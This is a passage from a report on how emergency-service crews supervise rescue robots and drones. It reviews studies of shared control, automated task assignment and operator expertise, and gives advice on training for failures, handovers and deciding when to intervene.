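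Pairs who shared the robots and pairs who divided them did not differ significantly in victims found, victims missed or errors. But people who shared the robots reported a lower workload, particularly less effort and frustration. Gao and colleagues think this is because partners could help each other. In pairs who shared, the partner with the higher workload had a lighter load than the same partner in pairs who divided the robots, and the partners differed more in how many victims they found. The better searcher seems to have taken on more of the work.

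Sharing also required more talking, an average of 178 seconds per 25-minute session compared with 53 seconds without sharing. Pairs who talked more made fewer errors, but only when they shared the robots. Some of these pairs divided the robots informally by number or location, while others announced each robot as they took it.

Gao and colleagues then built a computer model of the pairs. Sharing the robots helped most when victims appeared mainly on the cameras of one half of the robots, or when one operator was slow. A much slower operator worked about three times as long as their partner when the robots were divided, but only about 1.5 times as long when they were shared. Dividing the robots balanced the work better when it arrived evenly and one operator made less effort.

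Operators at a fire seldom have equal workloads. Suppose two wildfire operators have two drones each, each request for attention takes 40 seconds to handle, and the wind shifts on one side only. Drones on that side need attention after 60 seconds, and those on the other side after 240. By the queueing method used earlier, the operator on the side where the wind shifted is busy 69% of the time and the other 28%. If they share all four drones, each is busy about half the time.

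A reasonable compromise is to assign each operator specific drones but let both operators see every video feed and open request. An operator who takes over a partner's drone should say so aloud. This arrangement keeps responsibility clear during a quiet watch and lets one operator help the other during a surge.

The same experiment tested alerts for people to switch robots after 30 seconds with one. One version only suggested a switch, while another forced it five seconds later by selecting a different robot at random. In pairs whose robots were divided between them, the average time between a victim appearing on camera and someone marking the victim was 88 seconds with suggestions, 103 seconds without alerts and 129 seconds with forced switches. Gao and colleagues think forced switches interrupted people's work and meant they needed time to understand the new situation.

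The three versions differed significantly overall, but the researchers did not show that suggestions alone were better than no alerts. The alerts made no significant difference to this delay when pairs shared the robots, and they did not change the number of victims found in either arrangement. A service could try suggestions in an exercise, but forced switches look like a poor idea because they could take an operator away from a possible survivor.

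### Choosing who should help a robot

Software can also assign each problem to a particular person. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested this with a nursing robot that collected medicines. One person worked near the robot and the other supervised it from a screen. The software gave each person a score for every problem and chose the higher one:

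Score = capability × [urgency × (1 + speed) ÷ (1 + urgency) − share of past work]

Capability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the person's estimated abilities match the problem. Urgency also runs from 0 to 1. Speed is 1 minus the ratio of the person's average repair time to a time limit. The last term is the person's share of all the time spent on repairs so far.

Suppose operators A and B both have a capability of 1 and the limit is 100 seconds. A takes 40 seconds on average and has done 52% of the work, while B takes 60 seconds and has done 48%. For a problem with an urgency of 1, A scores 1.6 ÷ 2 − 0.52 = 0.28 and B scores 1.4 ÷ 2 − 0.48 = 0.22, so the problem goes to A, who is faster. If the urgency is 0.1, A scores −0.37 and B −0.35, so it goes to B, who has done less of the work.

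In this formula, lower capability wrongly raises a negative score. If A's capability fell to 0.5, A's score would rise from −0.37 to −0.19, and A would get the minor problem as a result. Applying capability only to the first part of the formula, before subtracting the share of past work, would avoid this.

Genua and colleagues compared their software with random assignment, using 20 people in ten pairs. The participants solved Sudoku puzzles whenever the robot did not need them.

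| Averages | Random assignment | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved within the time limit | 69% | 85% |
| Total time the robot waited for repairs | 313 s | 258 s |
| Difference between partners' repair times | 132 s | 34 s |
| Puzzles solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

The software clearly did better than random assignment, but a fire service would want to compare it with a simple rule, such as sending urgent problems to the person near the robot. That rule might have achieved much of the gain, because the nearby person solved almost every problem in time under both arrangements, while the remote person solved 41% with random assignment and 55% with the software. The software also had 20 minutes to learn about each pair and had information on every type of problem in advance.

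The share of past work is also a poor measure of who is busy now, because an operator who had a quiet first hour could receive a new request in the middle of an overload. Genua and colleagues cite earlier systems that monitor workload and redistribute tasks as it changes, but they point out that these systems do not account for people's skills. Workload and skills both matter at a fire. Until a system that accounts for both has been proven in exercises, a crew leader could keep to the halfway point from the surge procedure and pass the request to a qualified colleague.

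### How experience changes interventions

Experienced operators seem to wait longer before they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics, and five had substantial experience. Everyone watched the same recorded run of each tunnel and could intervene once, by marking a place for the robot to go. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see what would have happened.

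Novices intervened significantly earlier, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall, while the other two groups gave it more time to free itself. Experienced participants directed the robot away from trouble, but in one tunnel novices and the middle group sent it into the narrow passage where it would get stuck.

The robot explored significantly more ground after help from the two more knowledgeable groups than it did alone, but not after help from novices. In one tunnel, the robot did best with no help. It made its main mistake late in that run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

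Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. Among the 19 people who answered the question, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for the middle group.

The size of these differences is uncertain because only five participants were experienced. Participants could also intervene only once, which may have encouraged them to save the intervention, while a real operator could correct a bad first attempt. The study compared people with different backgrounds, so it does not show that a training course would make novices act like experts. Jiang and colleagues suggest adapting the robot to its operator instead, so that it asks novices for help more clearly and interrupts experts less often. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

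### Training for failures

A rescue team may go out only a few times a year, while a bomb squad may use its robot several times a month. Rescue teams therefore get little practice from real calls, and their training has to include the failures that operators will seldom meet otherwise.

Failures from past deployments make realistic training exercises. At the World Trade Center, one robot sent back black images for 1 minute 40 seconds of a seven-minute run before the crew lost contact and abandoned it. After an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia in 2006, a robot of more than 500 kilograms got stuck on rails about 700 metres inside. A crew can practise for these failures by covering a camera without warning or placing a robot where it cannot free itself. The instructor should sometimes do this while the operator is answering another request, because a robot can fail at a fire when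 the operator is busy.

In the nursing-robot study, participants practised each type of problem until they said they felt confident. The novices' ratings in the tunnel study suggest that feeling confident is a weak test. A better test is whether trainees make the right decision before the deadline, including on cases they have not seen.

The sensor reader, the search crew and the incident commander should join the training too. Burke concluded from the Miami study that search teams need a new shared understanding of how to search with a robot. For example, a commander who has seen how little a low camera shows inside a car may be slower to accept that the car is empty.

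### Training for handovers

A handover transfers the operator's understanding of the situation as well as the controls. The outgoing operator should tell the new one:

- where each drone is, what it is doing and who controls it
- which requests are open and when each one is due
- what each drone will do if nobody answers
- where the ground crews are and how they would get out
- which areas nobody has seen recently

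The new operator should repeat the open requests and deadlines, then say which drones they are taking. The outgoing operator keeps control until then. After the handover, an instructor can pause the exercise and ask the new operator the kind of questions used in a situation awareness test.

Before leaving, the outgoing operator should answer any request that the new operator could not answer in time. For example, if the new operator needs 90 seconds to catch up and 40 seconds to answer, the outgoing operator should answer any request due in less than 130 seconds. Each service can replace these figures with times from its own exercises.

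The crew should also practise an unplanned handover, in which the first operator falls ill or loses the radio link and cannot brief the second. The second operator then has to rely on the display and the log, and the crew will quickly learn whether these contain enough information.

### Training for takeovers after a long quiet spell

At least some takeover drills should begin after an uneventful watch as long as a real one, at the hour when the crew would normally work, because a drill that starts as soon as the operator sits down misses much of the difficulty. The instructor can then plant a warm patch without an alert, or trigger help requests from several drones at once. If the log shows that the operator was slow to notice the problem, a better alert may help; if the operator was slow to understand it, the crew may need a better map.

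These exercises take hours and produce few events, so a service will also need shorter drills. An operator could have 90 seconds to explain what each drone in an unfamiliar scene is doing before taking control of one. This lets operators practise understanding a situation quickly, but it cannot show whether they would have noticed the problem themselves during a night shift.

### Training operators when not to intervene

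Operators also need to learn when a robot can recover without help. Suppose 80% of a robot's stops end within 20 seconds on their own, and freeing it by hand takes 40 seconds. If the operator steps in immediately, each stop takes 40 seconds of attention. If the operator waits 20 seconds first, only one stop in five needs help, so the average falls to eight seconds. The robot is also stopped for less time, at most 28 seconds on average instead of 40.

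That rule would be dangerous if the robot were blocking a stairwell or protecting a crew with its water, so the operator has to consider both the robot's chance of recovering and how its delay could affect people nearby. The rule also does not apply to decisions that the service has reserved for a person.

Recorded missions are an inexpensive way to teach operators when to intervene. A trainee watches a robot slow down, decides whether to intervene and, if so, marks where to send it. The instructor then shows a simulation of the result beside what the robot would have done alone. The recordings should include robots that recover, robots that stay stuck, and robots that keep moving but search the wrong place. Instructors need to count both unnecessary and missed interventions.

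No single interval between drills will suit every crew. A service can compare an operator's first run in each session with the last run in the previous one. If the first run falls below the required standard, the next session should come sooner.
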